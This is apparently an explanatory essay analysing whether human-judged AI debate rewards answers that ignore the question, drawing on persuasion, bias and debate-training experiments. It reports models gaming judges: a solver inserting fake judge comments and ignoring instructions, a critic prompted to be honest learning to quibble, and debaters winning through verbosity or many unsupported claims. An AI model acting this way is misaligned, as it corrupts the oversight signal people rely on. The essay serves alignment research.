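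The set of true answers grows too, and Alice can search it for something convincing. But she can only use what is true, while Bob can design a claim around whatever the judge finds hard to doubt. Collman guesses that most judges would tend to prefer a radical solution that promises to save the world to advice to follow the rules and trust that things will work out. He adds that developers can choose their judges, so he isn't sure how much this matters.

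### Claims with too little support

The same freedom affects the rest of the debate. Each statement that Bob spends supporting one claim could instead introduce another.

Suppose Bob has six statements left, and each of his claims would be worth 10 if true. The judge gives an unsupported claim a 30% chance of being true, and one statement of support raises that to 50%. If the judge credits Bob with each claim's value multiplied by its probability, a statement of support adds 2 to his credit and a new claim adds 3. Bob therefore makes six unsupported claims and gets credit for 18, while one claim with five statements of support would get him at most 10.

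Collman thinks this is probably undesirable but isn't certain, because some claims are useful even when the judge has little confidence in them. Say Bob claims that a common clay removes a pollutant from drinking water. If he's right, a town will save £1 million, and engineers can find out for £200 by putting some clay in a small reservoir. The test is worth running if there is more than a 1 in 5,000 chance that he's right, so if the judge already thinks the chance is 30%, arguing further for the claim would waste space.

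The town needs far more confidence if it can't test the claim first. Rebuilding its treatment works around the clay would lose it £9 million if Bob were wrong, so it should go ahead only if the chance that he's right is above 90%. A bare claim with a 30% chance of being right would therefore not help the town.

Collman says that a system would be great if it produced many important hypotheses that people could test easily and safely, even if it didn't argue for them very well. He worries that some tests will look safe when they aren't. If there is a 1% chance that the clay ruins the town's water supply at a cost of £9 million, the expected cost of the test rises from £200 to £90,200. The test is then worth running only if Bob's claim has at least a 9% chance of being true.

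Alice could warn the judge about the reservoir, but she can make only a limited number of statements. If the warning would take 3 off Bob's credit and a new claim would add 4 to her own, she will make the new claim. She has reason to give the warning only if the judge takes the danger seriously enough. Likewise, Bob would support his claim about the treatment works if the judge gave him no credit for it below 90%. Debaters give their claims too little support when the judge gives a bare claim more credit than it is worth to someone who has to act on it.

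### People give credit for quantity

Persuasion experiments suggest that people often fail to tell useful information from persuasive claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person arguing for it, and then rated it again. In the control condition, participants discussed a non-political topic.

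The models changed people's ratings by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours researching them and stood to win up to £1,000. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. After the debaters were coached against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human writing speed and to messages about as long as the debaters'.

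That restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the models made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

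If debate judges respond in the same way, Bob's six bare claims are a good strategy. But the restriction changed the models' speed, message length and number of claims together, and the comparison across groups is only a correlation. Neither result shows that adding one more claim to a given conversation would make it more persuasive. There was also no opponent, so nobody was rewarded for pointing out a persuader's false claims, which is Alice's role.

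The fourth study tested whether persuasion changed what people did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, talking with the AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. A judge who votes for a plan over "4" must also act as well as change their mind. But no one had told the participants to keep their money, so the study doesn't show how easily an AI could persuade someone to break a rule.

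The models' effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on giving about four and a half months after the donation study. This fading offers little protection in a debate, because the judge votes before the effects have had time to fade, and training uses that vote.

### Style can win votes even with an opponent

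In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants each read both sides of one AI-written debate about a detective story and judge it. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 68 debates were based on four stories. In 64 of them, the researchers altered one side's arguments to exploit a bias, by putting key information early, using fallacies, adding jargon or arguing at greater length. They altered the correct side and the incorrect side equally often.

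The alterations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Speaking order made a larger difference. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

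A shift of 8.6 percentage points can change which kind of answer training favours. In the small model of training, debaters learn to give whichever kind of answer wins more than half the time. If 45% of judges would choose an answer that ignores the question on its merits, the shift would raise that to about 54%, and training would start to favour such answers. If only 10% would choose it, the shift would raise that to about 19%, and training would still favour direct answers.

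This calculation goes beyond what Liu and colleagues tested. Both of their debaters answered the question by naming a suspect, and participants earned an extra 50 cents for choosing the right suspect. The study shows that style can affect which answer people believe, but it doesn't show whether style can make them reward something that isn't an answer.

The design may also have made the techniques look more effective than they would be in a real debate. The researchers kept an altered debate only if it had moved at least one of six AI models towards the altered side and none away from it. They also left the other debater's statements unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out a new fallacy. A trained opponent would have reason to do so, and it might help. Only about 30% of participants correctly identified the altered side, and they voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the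 others. The researchers had told the models to use these techniques, so we don't know whether training would teach debaters to use them.

Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. The stories contained physical evidence, but a judge assessing a plan to reduce existential risk may have very little.

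### When leaving the question is sometimes right

A commenter asked Collman whether a rational judge would refuse to reward answers that ignore the question. The commenter's reasoning was that if rewarding such answers is good, there is no problem, and if it is bad, the judge can refuse. The debaters might still trick the judge into rewarding them, but that would happen because people are easy to manipulate, not because the judge rationally cares about consequences.

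Collman replied that he had written about judges who care about consequences and had not assumed that they are rational. He expects all people and groups to have inconsistencies that optimal debaters would exploit. He agreed that the problem arises only where manipulation is possible, but argued that correct exceptions make manipulated ones harder to detect, because an observer can't easily tell the two apart.

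The dilemma treats all such answers as equally good or bad, but a judge could be right to reward the fire report and still do harm by rewarding such answers in general. A judge who knows how often debaters fool them may still have good reason to refuse to reward them. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 debates contain a real reason to leave the question, and the judge recognises 95 of them. In the other 9,900, debaters persuade the judge with a bad reason one time in ten. The judge then makes 95 correct exceptions and 990 mistaken ones, so when Bob convinces this judge, there is only about a 9% chance that he is right. The judge should vote for him only if a correct exception does more than ten times as much good as a mistaken one does harm.

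The commenter is therefore right about a judge who knows and applies these figures. Real judges are unlikely to know them, because they can't tell by feel whether they have been fooled.

Collman's point about cover is stronger when manipulation is rare. With the figures above, an overseer who assumed that every exception was a mistake would be right 91% of the time. But if hollow reasons succeeded only once in a thousand debates, there would be about ten mistaken exceptions and 95 correct ones. Investigating every exception would then produce more than nine false alarms for each real problem, and the overseer might stop investigating. Rare mistakes can still be serious, especially if they come from a system that is deliberately misleading the judge.

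Some exceptions are easy to check. If Alice says the building is on fire, the judge can look for smoke. The numbers matter most for claims the judge can assess only by listening to more argument.

### When a good reputation leads to bad votes

Suppose the judge can recognise hollow plans and wants to reject them. After several rejections, debaters may mistake this judge for one who always votes for the direct answer and stop offering plans. The judge then has a reason to reward a hollow plan so that debaters keep offering plans.

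Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, showed that a similar concern can eliminate all the gains people would get from dealing with each other. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, extended the result to a wider class of games. In the original example, each motorist's car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Motorists can see which repairs earlier customers received but not which ones they needed. The right repair gives both the motorist and an honest mechanic a payoff of *u*, and the wrong one gives each of them −*w*, where *w* is larger than *u*. A motorist who stays away gets a payoff of zero.

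If everyone knows the mechanic is honest, motorists come and get the right repair. Now suppose they think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is dishonest and replaces every engine. An honest mechanic replaces half of them, so each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is dishonest. With *u* = 1 and *w* = 2, motorists stay away once the probability that the mechanic is dishonest is above two-thirds, which takes eight new engines in a row.

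Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and the eighth car needs a new one too. Replacing it would drive away all future customers. A tune-up would be the wrong repair, but it would prove that the mechanic isn't the dishonest kind, so a mechanic who cares enough about future business will do it. The eighth motorist can predict that the repair won't depend on what the car needs, whichever kind of mechanic it is, and stays away because the expected payoff is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5.

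Seven engine replacements are therefore enough to lose all the customers. This creates the same temptation after six, and so on back to the first car. The more the mechanic cares about the future, the closer the average payoff gets to zero.

Ely and colleagues identify two main conditions for this result. Customers must be able to stay away, and anything the mechanic does to attract them must have some chance of looking like dishonesty. Letting customers find out later whether a repair worked doesn't solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. The problem can disappear if customers can see exactly how the mechanic responds to each fault, or if they think it likely enough that the mechanic always makes honest repairs.

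A debate judge can face the mechanic's temptation without the same collapse. Suppose 80% of Bob's plans are sound, and a careful judge rewards only those. Bob sees only the votes, and initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the judge is strict and always votes for "4". Two rejections raise this to 20%, and a third would raise it to 56%. A plan would then be more likely to lose than win, so Bob would stop offering them. If his third plan is hollow, the careful judge may vote for it anyway to keep him offering plans. *Reputation in Markets* (2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, calls this kind of response to reputation "pandering".

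A motorist avoids a mechanic who panders because the wrong repair is costly. But Bob benefits from a judge who panders, because his chance of winning with the third plan rises from about 64% to 80%, so he keeps offering plans. The judge is worse off because it rewards a hollow plan, and Bob has less reason to check whether that plan is sound. In this example the judge has to pander only once, since a strict judge would never have voted for any plan.

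The judge may not have to do it, because debaters usually know more about the plans than the judge does, whereas the mechanic's problem arises because customers know less than the mechanic. If Bob knows that his first two plans were hollow, he can see that the judge was right to reject them, so he has no reason to think the judge is strict. The danger returns if the judge sometimes rejects sound plans by mistake, because Bob can't tell those mistakes from strictness.

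The mechanic is more like a debater who knows whether an alarm is real. Suppose judges stop listening to debaters who seem to raise alarms whatever the question is. After several real alarms, Alice might answer "one o'clock" during another fire so that judges will believe her later. She would do this only if she cared about later debates, and training usually rewards her just for winning the current one. Ely and Välimäki also show that everyone can avoid these losses if they all have long-run goals. A judge who expects to hear from Alice again has a reason to check one of her alarms, even at some loss, to find out whether to trust the next.

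## What have experiments shown about the answers judges reward?

No published experiment seems to give a judge the choice between a direct answer and a more valuable one that ignores the question, although Collman invited ideas for one in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*. Some debate experiments assign each debater an answer to defend. Others have one debater propose a solution and ask the judge whether it is right. Neither design lets the judge vote for a more valuable answer that ignores the question.

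These experiments still test parts of Collman's argument. They show which kinds of argument win votes, whether judges check what debaters tell them, and how much judges' verdicts change the debaters.

### Informative arguments for a fixed answer

The best evidence that debate rewards information comes from *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies of a Llama 3 model read a short story and debated a question about it, with one assigned to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. It gave the probability that each answer was correct, and training rewarded debaters for raising the probability of their own answer.

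The debaters quoted 96% more words from the story after training than before. The researchers also trained "consultants", which argue for an assigned answer with no opponent. After training, they quoted 70% less, although the results varied so much that this drop was barely statistically significant. By the end, 98% of what a consultant quoted in its second speech repeated quotations from its first.

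Versions of the debater that won more often with the trained judge also won more often with an ordinary GPT-4o, which they had not trained with. The correlation between the two win rates was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants had probably learned more about the quirks of one particular judge.

In this study, the argument improved, but the researchers had already fixed the answer it supported. A quotation from the story helps the judge decide which answer is correct, so even an honest judge with no interest in later debates will reward it. Bob's plan doesn't help an honest judge decide what 2 + 2 is. Rewarding it would mean accepting the loss *c*, whereas the judge in the study never had to accept a loss to reward a useful quotation. The study therefore can't show whether a judge has reason to reward an informative answer.

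The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 68% of the time after hearing one consultant. Most of that difference came from seeing the evidence for both answers. When the judge read speeches side by side from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time. Letting the debaters refute each other added only two percentage points, which is discouraging for a judge who relies on one debater to expose the other's hollow plans.

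People also change their minds after a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper also reports an improvement on related subtopics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence of a real effect. The judges were deciding what was true, so we can't infer from these results what they would reward once they had decided.

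### Does the judge check what a debater offers?

A judge who wants to reward valuable plans must be able to assess them, or at least the objections to them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured a similar ability on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared the weaker model's verdicts with those it gave when it heard only the proposer.

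The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. They also reviewed the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checked for itself, without a critic | Judge checked for itself, with a critic |
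|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the third row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The last two changes were not statistically significant.

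Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions, reducing the rate of such mistakes by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the judge often summarised the critic's opinion as if it were a witness statement and checked less itself. The critic in those pairs was also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so we can't tell how much a more careful judge would have gained.

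In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June rewrite of an earlier post, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added a set of maths problems and concluded that debate helps when the judge is above some threshold of capability. Their May paper had reported that the judge's raw ability did not predict which pairs would benefit. Five pairs are too few to settle which finding is right, especially as the logic puzzles were much harder than the programming problems.

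A weak judge may make little use of a good objection. If Alice says that Bob's plan would poison a reservoir, the judge has to examine that claim, and some judges in the experiments checked less for themselves once they had a critic to listen to. Further argument may not help either, since nearly all the benefit of having a critic came from its first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's score.

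The judge only labeled a solution correct or incorrect, and the researchers did not train the debaters on its verdicts. Its verdict could not get it a useful answer or improve later answers. The experiment therefore tested the judge's ability to assess solutions, but not its incentive to reward more informative answers.

### Rewards overrode the debaters' instructions

Collman's argument depends on votes changing what debaters do, even when developers have told them to do something else. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides good evidence that they do. A Gemini model wrote solutions to competition maths problems and also played the critic. A smaller Gemini model, whose parameters stayed fixed, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

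In one version, the critic was prompted to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and objecting only to flaws that mattered. But it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it raised the same quibbles as a critic prompted to attack.

The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and once wrote that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". It learned during training to ignore this instruction, and reached about the same accuracy as a solver with normal instructions.

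If judges rewarded answers that ignore the question, telling debaters to stick to the question would probably do little to prevent such answers. The experiment can't show that judges have a reason to reward them, because its judge is a model with fixed parameters and no use for mathematics, so it gains nothing from getting better solutions later.

Some of the answers that won votes did stray from the problem. Without a critic, the solver learned to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. The fake comments appeared about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. These tactics went with high rewards for wrong answers, although pointing out a flaw in a question can be more useful than answering it. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to insert fake comments, though it still occasionally called a problem flawed. Its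 best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers.

In a side experiment without a critic, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem. It sometimes preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness, and the solver learned to exploit this faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a judge passing over the better direct answer. But both solutions addressed the problem, and the experiment gives no evidence that the judge's other reasons had to do with useful information or the consequences of its vote.

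### Debaters that barely learned

Debaters can also fail to learn anything from votes. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models with a protocol called prover–estimator debate. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, an estimator gives the probability that each is true, and the prover chooses the one whose estimate it rates least accurate. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for a trusted checker to settle.

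The protocol was designed to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in a part of the argument that nobody can check. Guan and Hou tested it on reading-comprehension questions. Their main runs used a Llama model with one billion parameters for each role, and larger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) did the final checking. They trained the estimator at every iteration to give accurate probabilities and updated the prover at every fifth, so 100 iterations included 20 prover updates.

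According to the paper's abstract, the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or collapsed into "non-informative equilibria". The measurements suggest something simpler, because the prover hardly changed from the model it started as and its average reward stayed mostly below zero. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no clear upward trend. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same way.

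If a prover has barely tried any other strategy, we can't conclude that it has reached an equilibrium. Similarly, if *p* didn't change after a few weak updates in the small model of training described earlier, we couldn't tell whether *q* was above or below one half.

In a sample debate from a larger, three-billion-parameter version, the prover's smaller claims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support. The prover's average reward stayed near zero, and nothing suggests that training taught it to drift. The estimator's guesses in that debate were all close to 50%, even though it could read the passage.

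Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, not merely from small scale, though they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. The eight-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 iterations, so testing the explanation properly would take much more computation. Whatever its cause, the failure is not evidence that judges lack a reason to reward informative answers, because the estimator never chose between two answers and the prover started from a claim it was given.

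### Do judges reward longer answers?

A preference for length would matter because a long answer can look informative without being so. In early runs of the Gemini experiment, the critic had no word limit. Its criticisms grew much longer, and it soon won almost every debate. Models of this kind solve roughly two-thirds of these problems, so the critic was presumably winning against many correct solutions. The researchers attributed its success to the judge's bias towards verbose text and restored the balance by penalising criticisms longer than a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

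With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and started using bold type and emphatic language. It sometimes dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy remained stable. The researchers now think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also regret the word limits, because a subtle mistake can take more than 150 words to explain.

Those early runs don't isolate the effect of length, since a longer criticism may also contain more objections or have a different tone. A cleaner test would have the judge compare two criticisms with the same content, one of them padded. The bias experiment by Liu and colleagues couldn't establish an effect of length alone.

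Some older evidence comes from a questionnaire that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) sent to 21 human judges for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Of the 16 who replied, nine said that longer arguments were easier to judge and six saw no difference. Thirteen said they relied mostly on quotations from the text. A judge who finds long arguments easier to judge doesn't necessarily vote for them, and these judges may have liked length because it left room for quotations.

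Comparable measurements are harder to find for answers that stray from the question. A longer criticism of a maths solution is still about the solution, so judges' preference for length doesn't show how they would treat a plan offered in reply to a sum. It does suggest that Bob's plan might gain votes simply by being longer than "4", and a fair test would have to rule that out.

### Rating a reply by what happens next

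Developers also train language models on preferences without debate. A rater compares two replies to a user, normally seeing only the conversation so far, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that rating replies without seeing the later conversation leads models to guess what an ambiguous request means when they should ask.

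If 60% of users who ask "Who won the last World Cup?" mean the men's football tournament and 40% mean the women's, a model that always names the men's winner is right 60% of the time. Asking which tournament the user means might raise that to 95%, but the user has to send another message. If that nuisance is as bad as losing 10 percentage points of accuracy, asking scores 85 and guessing scores 60. If 95% of users mean the men's tournament, guessing scores 95, so the model should just answer.

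A rater who sees only the first reply may well prefer a guess to a clarifying question, because the guess at least names a winner. Zhang and colleagues instead simulated later turns and labelled each reply by its expected outcome. Models trained on these labels did 5% better than models trained on ordinary labels, on a measure of how well a system recovers the answers different users wanted. The method could also teach models to answer directly when a question needed no clarification.

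A clarifying question is not a direct answer, so this shows that looking ahead can reverse a preference for direct answers. It also shows that a model can learn to answer directly in some contexts and not in others. Collman expected debaters to clarify the question at first and ignore it only later, and here raters would have a good reason to reward the clarification.

But the labels reflect a different kind of consequence from the one Collman's judge considers. A clarifying question about the tournament helps the user in the same conversation, whether or not anyone later rates the reply, so a rater could prefer it without knowing that ratings train the model. Collman's judge has already received any benefit from the answer and is weighing how the vote will affect other answers.

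The labels also came from a simulation, which had no instruction it could disobey and nothing to gain or lose from the result, so the study can't show whether a person would accept a loss *c* to encourage more useful replies. And a clarifying question still helps the user get an answer to what they asked, unlike a plan for averting catastrophe given in reply to "What is 2 + 2?"

The effect of a clarifying question is also much easier to predict than that of a plan for reducing existential risk. The question's effect shows up within a turn or two, so a simulation can estimate it. Scoring the plan in the same way would require predicting its effects over many years, and a judge who relied on the debaters for that prediction would again face the problem of persuasive claims.

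### A direct test

A direct test would offer judges a useful answer whose value they know, then vary what their vote changes. Human judges could see an easy question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" One debater would answer "Canberra", and the other would give a code that the judge could exchange for 50 pence at the end. The code would work whoever won, so the judge would get B just by reading it, as in a real debate. Judges would be told to choose the answer that best answers the question and would receive 20 pence for doing so, which is the measurable part of *c*.

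Each judge casts one vote and then reads several more pairs of answers. If the judge voted for the code, an automatic rule makes a code 10 percentage points more likely to appear in each later pair. That is worth an average of 5 pence per pair. The experimenters tell judges all of this truthfully and check that they understand it.

| Later pairs of answers | Expected gain from voting for the code | Payment lost | Vote that earns more |
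|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0p | 20p | Canberra |
| 2 | 10p | 20p | Canberra |
| 4 | 20p | 20p | Neither |
| 10 | 50p | 20p | The code |

If judges respond to the effect on later answers, votes for the code should be rare in the first row and common in the last. They should also become more common as later codes become more valuable, except in the first row, which has no later pairs. If the visibility objection is right, raising the value of today's code from 50 pence to £5 should make no difference in the first row.

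If judges voted for the £5 code in the first row anyway, that would suggest they reward useful information out of gratitude, or because an answer about a capital city seems silly by comparison. Such judges would train debaters to ignore questions even if the judges had no incentive to. If judges voted for "Canberra" in every row, Collman's argument would need higher stakes or more persuasive debaters than this experiment can provide.

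The experimenters should separately ask judges which answer better answers the question. Otherwise, they can't rule out that a judge who voted for the code had misread the instruction. Asking before the vote might remind judges to obey the instruction, so half should be asked before voting and half afterwards. Both answers should also be the same length, padded harmlessly if necessary.

Collman expects debaters to persuade the judge, so some judges should read a short argument from each side. One debater can explain that a vote for the code will bring more codes, and the other can argue for following the instruction. The experimenters could avoid building in the expected result by paying different people to write each side's arguments and giving the winner a bonus. Comparing these judges with those who read no arguments would show how much judges' votes depend on persuasion.

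Two further changes would test other parts of the payoff. First, the experimenters could pass only the winning answer to a second participant, who could also use the code. The vote would then have value even if no debates followed. Second, they could ask judges who gave "the most true, useful information", the wording from Irving and colleagues, and pay them for following it. The code should then win easily. If judges still preferred "Canberra", they would probably be assuming that "useful" means useful as an answer.

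An experiment would need about 200 judges in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in votes for the code, at the usual 5% significance level. Such a rise would show that some judges respond to the incentive. It wouldn't be enough to make debaters ignore questions in the small model of training, where the code's share of votes has to pass one half.

The same test would be easy to run on model judges, which supply most of the reward in practice. A model can't spend 50 pence, so the prompt would have to describe a benefit to users instead. The result would show how the model votes when it reads about such a benefit. Those votes shape the debaters' training, whatever the model's reasons for them.

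The automatic rule stands in for training, so this test shows how judges respond if they believe their votes will bring more useful answers. Checking whether that belief is correct requires a second experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a small model on votes for codes and another on votes for direct answers, then ask both copies new questions on unrelated subjects. If the first copy volunteers useful information, they can measure how much each vote contributed. The first copy may instead learn only to hand out codes, including codes that don't work.

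## Which rules keep the judge to the question, and what do they cost?

A judge has reason to vote for Bob's plan over "4" when the vote's effects on users (*O*) and on later debates (*F*) together outweigh *c*, the loss from breaking the instruction. An operator who wants direct answers can try to shrink *O* or *F*, raise *c*, or stop debaters from offering the plan. Collman considers several such rules in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* and doubts that most of them are promising.

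### Throwing away the answers that people judge

One idea, which Collman calls the counterfactual oracle trick, is to use human verdicts only for training. When a person judges a debate, developers train the debaters on the verdict and discard the winning answer. Users see an answer only when an AI model that predicts human verdicts has judged the debate.

It makes *O* zero for the human judge. On the town website, voting for the tap water warning would no longer warn anybody, because nobody would read the winning answer. But *F* stays the same, and Collman concludes that Bob still wins, now only because the judge wants to encourage answers like his.

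The rule does better than that when a reward model follows the majority, because *F* is then usually zero for each judge as well, leaving only *c*. If a single vote can change the model, *F* reintroduces part of *O*, because a vote for the water notice trains the AI judge to release such notices to later users.

The operator loses some answers this way. That hardly matters if people judge only one debate in a thousand, unless one of those answers is urgent and the judge isn't allowed to pass it on.

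### Choosing a different judge

Collman also imagines recruiting a judge called "Kant 2.0", after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that some duties bind people whatever the consequences. For this judge *c* has no limit, so *O* and *F* can never outweigh it.

Collman doubts that *c* would stay unlimited, because a capable debater might persuade even this judge to care about consequences. He also worries about information hazards, which are truths that do harm when they spread. A judge who considers only whether an answer is right would vote for a correct recipe for nerve gas. A second judge who cares about consequences might solve this by checking the chosen answer before release.

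The second judge should only be able to block answers. Blocking "4" doesn't release the plan instead, so *O* gives this judge little reason to block it. But if a block also lowered Alice's reward, the second judge could use blocks to shape the debaters, and *F* would return. If a block didn't lower her reward, training would never discourage the nerve gas recipe.

Collman concludes that no human judge would keep to the rules in all circumstances, and that we wouldn't want a system based on the values of one who did. Better judges could make a big difference to when the problem appears, but he doesn't think they can solve it. His point about values seems too strong for many questions. An examiner who ignores a business plan in a mathematics paper may still care a great deal about consequences outside the exam hall. The judge's values matter more on a question like which immigration policy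 is best.

The unreflective judge that drocta suggested needs no principles. The vote still trains the debaters, so *F* doesn't change, but this judge doesn't consider *F* when deciding.

But Bob can explain *F* to the judge, so, as Collman told drocta, the judge doesn't have to come up with the reasoning alone. Suppose one judge in five would vote for the plan without hearing an explanation, and Bob's explanation persuades half of the others. His share of the vote rises from 20% to 60%, which is enough in the small model of training to turn debaters away from the question. The operator could forbid debaters to mention the effects of a vote. That rule wouldn't help in the burning building example, where a judge who never thinks about later debates may still find it absurd to reward "one o'clock".

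Collman comes to think that reliable answers from highly capable debaters require a non-human judge in every debate. That judge would have to use debate to further human values within certain constraints, instead of applying those values to each verdict. He doesn't know how to build one, but thinks there may be an approach he would trust.

A judge model trained on people's votes also picks up their aims, which training on an answer key avoids. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training a judge on reading-comprehension questions with known answers while the debaters learned to convince it. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a model that never saw the arguments stayed at about 67%.

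Writing the key requires knowing the answers, but people want to use debate for questions whose answers nobody knows. The update proposes training the judge on questions with known answers, freezing it, and then using it to train debaters on a new task. This judge would have no stake in later debates. But in training it would only have chosen between two answers to the question, so we can't tell what it would do if a debater offered a plan for averting catastrophe instead.

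### An advocate for the rules

Operators could add a third AI agent whose only job is to argue that the judge should follow the instruction. If it succeeds, the judge puts a higher value on *c* or a lower value on *F*.

Collman sees two problems with the advocate. Training it probably requires human verdicts, so the judge must already be reliable. And if a persuasive argument for following the rules existed, Alice could give the direct answer and make the argument herself. If debaters that play optimally don't do this, he reasons, the argument must usually fail. An advocate might still rescue some debates, as what Collman calls a "saving throw", because an argument that works 30% of the time would sometimes help even though Alice couldn't rely on it.

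Whether 30% is enough depends on how the judges would otherwise vote. If 90% would choose the plan over "4" and the advocate persuades 30% of them to switch, 63% still choose the plan, and training still favours it. If only 70% would have chosen the plan, the advocate brings that down to 49%, so training favours direct answers. An unreliable advocate could therefore change which kind of answer training favours while judges are fairly evenly split. It has no effect once both debaters offer plans, because there is no direct answer for it to defend.

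Competitive debating is a discouraging precedent. In US policy debate, a team can argue that its opponents have strayed from the set topic, which is called a topicality argument. Yet a former competitive debater, commenting on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), says that in the formats where people compete hardest to win, they often don't debate the announced resolution at all. This is one person's account of a game that its players enjoy for its own sake. But in this account, debaters and judges drift away from the question even though no debater is offering the judge anything as valuable as saving the world.

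### Leaving it to a coin

In response to the worry that non-answers will damage training, Collman prefers a judge who votes partly at random to one who strictly follows the rules. He guesses that a judge with this worry would stick to the question only when the non-answer isn't much more valuable than the answer.

Randomising doesn't change *O*, *F* or *c*. A judge who prefers the plan has no reason to follow a coin toss that picks "4", so the operator would have to toss the coin and overrule the judge. Suppose 80% of judges would vote for the plan. If the operator replaces a share *r* of verdicts with an automatic win for the direct answer, the plan wins 0.8(1 − *r*) of the time, which is less than half if *r* is above 3/8.

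That requires a program that can recognise a direct answer. An operator with one could overrule every vote for a plan, but would then lose the fire report too. Using a coin with fixed odds doesn't keep the fire report either, because debaters still settle on one kind of answer. Letting the odds depend on the question, as Collman suggests, might keep it, but someone then has to decide which questions are trivial before hearing the debaters.

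### Judging one step at a time

Irving and colleagues describe a version of debate with a new pair of agents at every step. The judge decides who won each exchange, so a later agent has no reason to defend a lie told by an earlier one on the same side. They note that judging each exchange may be much harder than judging a whole debate.

Collman expects judging by steps to be less vulnerable, because a judge who looks at one step will probably see the conclusion "break the rules" without the argument for it. He thinks that judge will probably still follow its instructions. Judging by steps therefore hides *F* from the judge without reducing it. Collman thinks the problem still recurs at every step unless developers discard the transcript and somehow make the judge forget it. He is also wary of claiming that a superintelligence couldn't persuade a well-trained judge in 1,000 characters.

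*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) sets out detailed rules of this kind, developed at OpenAI with people playing the debaters. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four short claims, totalling at most 250 characters. Each can then object to the other's argument. A debater who receives an objection either concedes it, which adds it to their own argument, or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.

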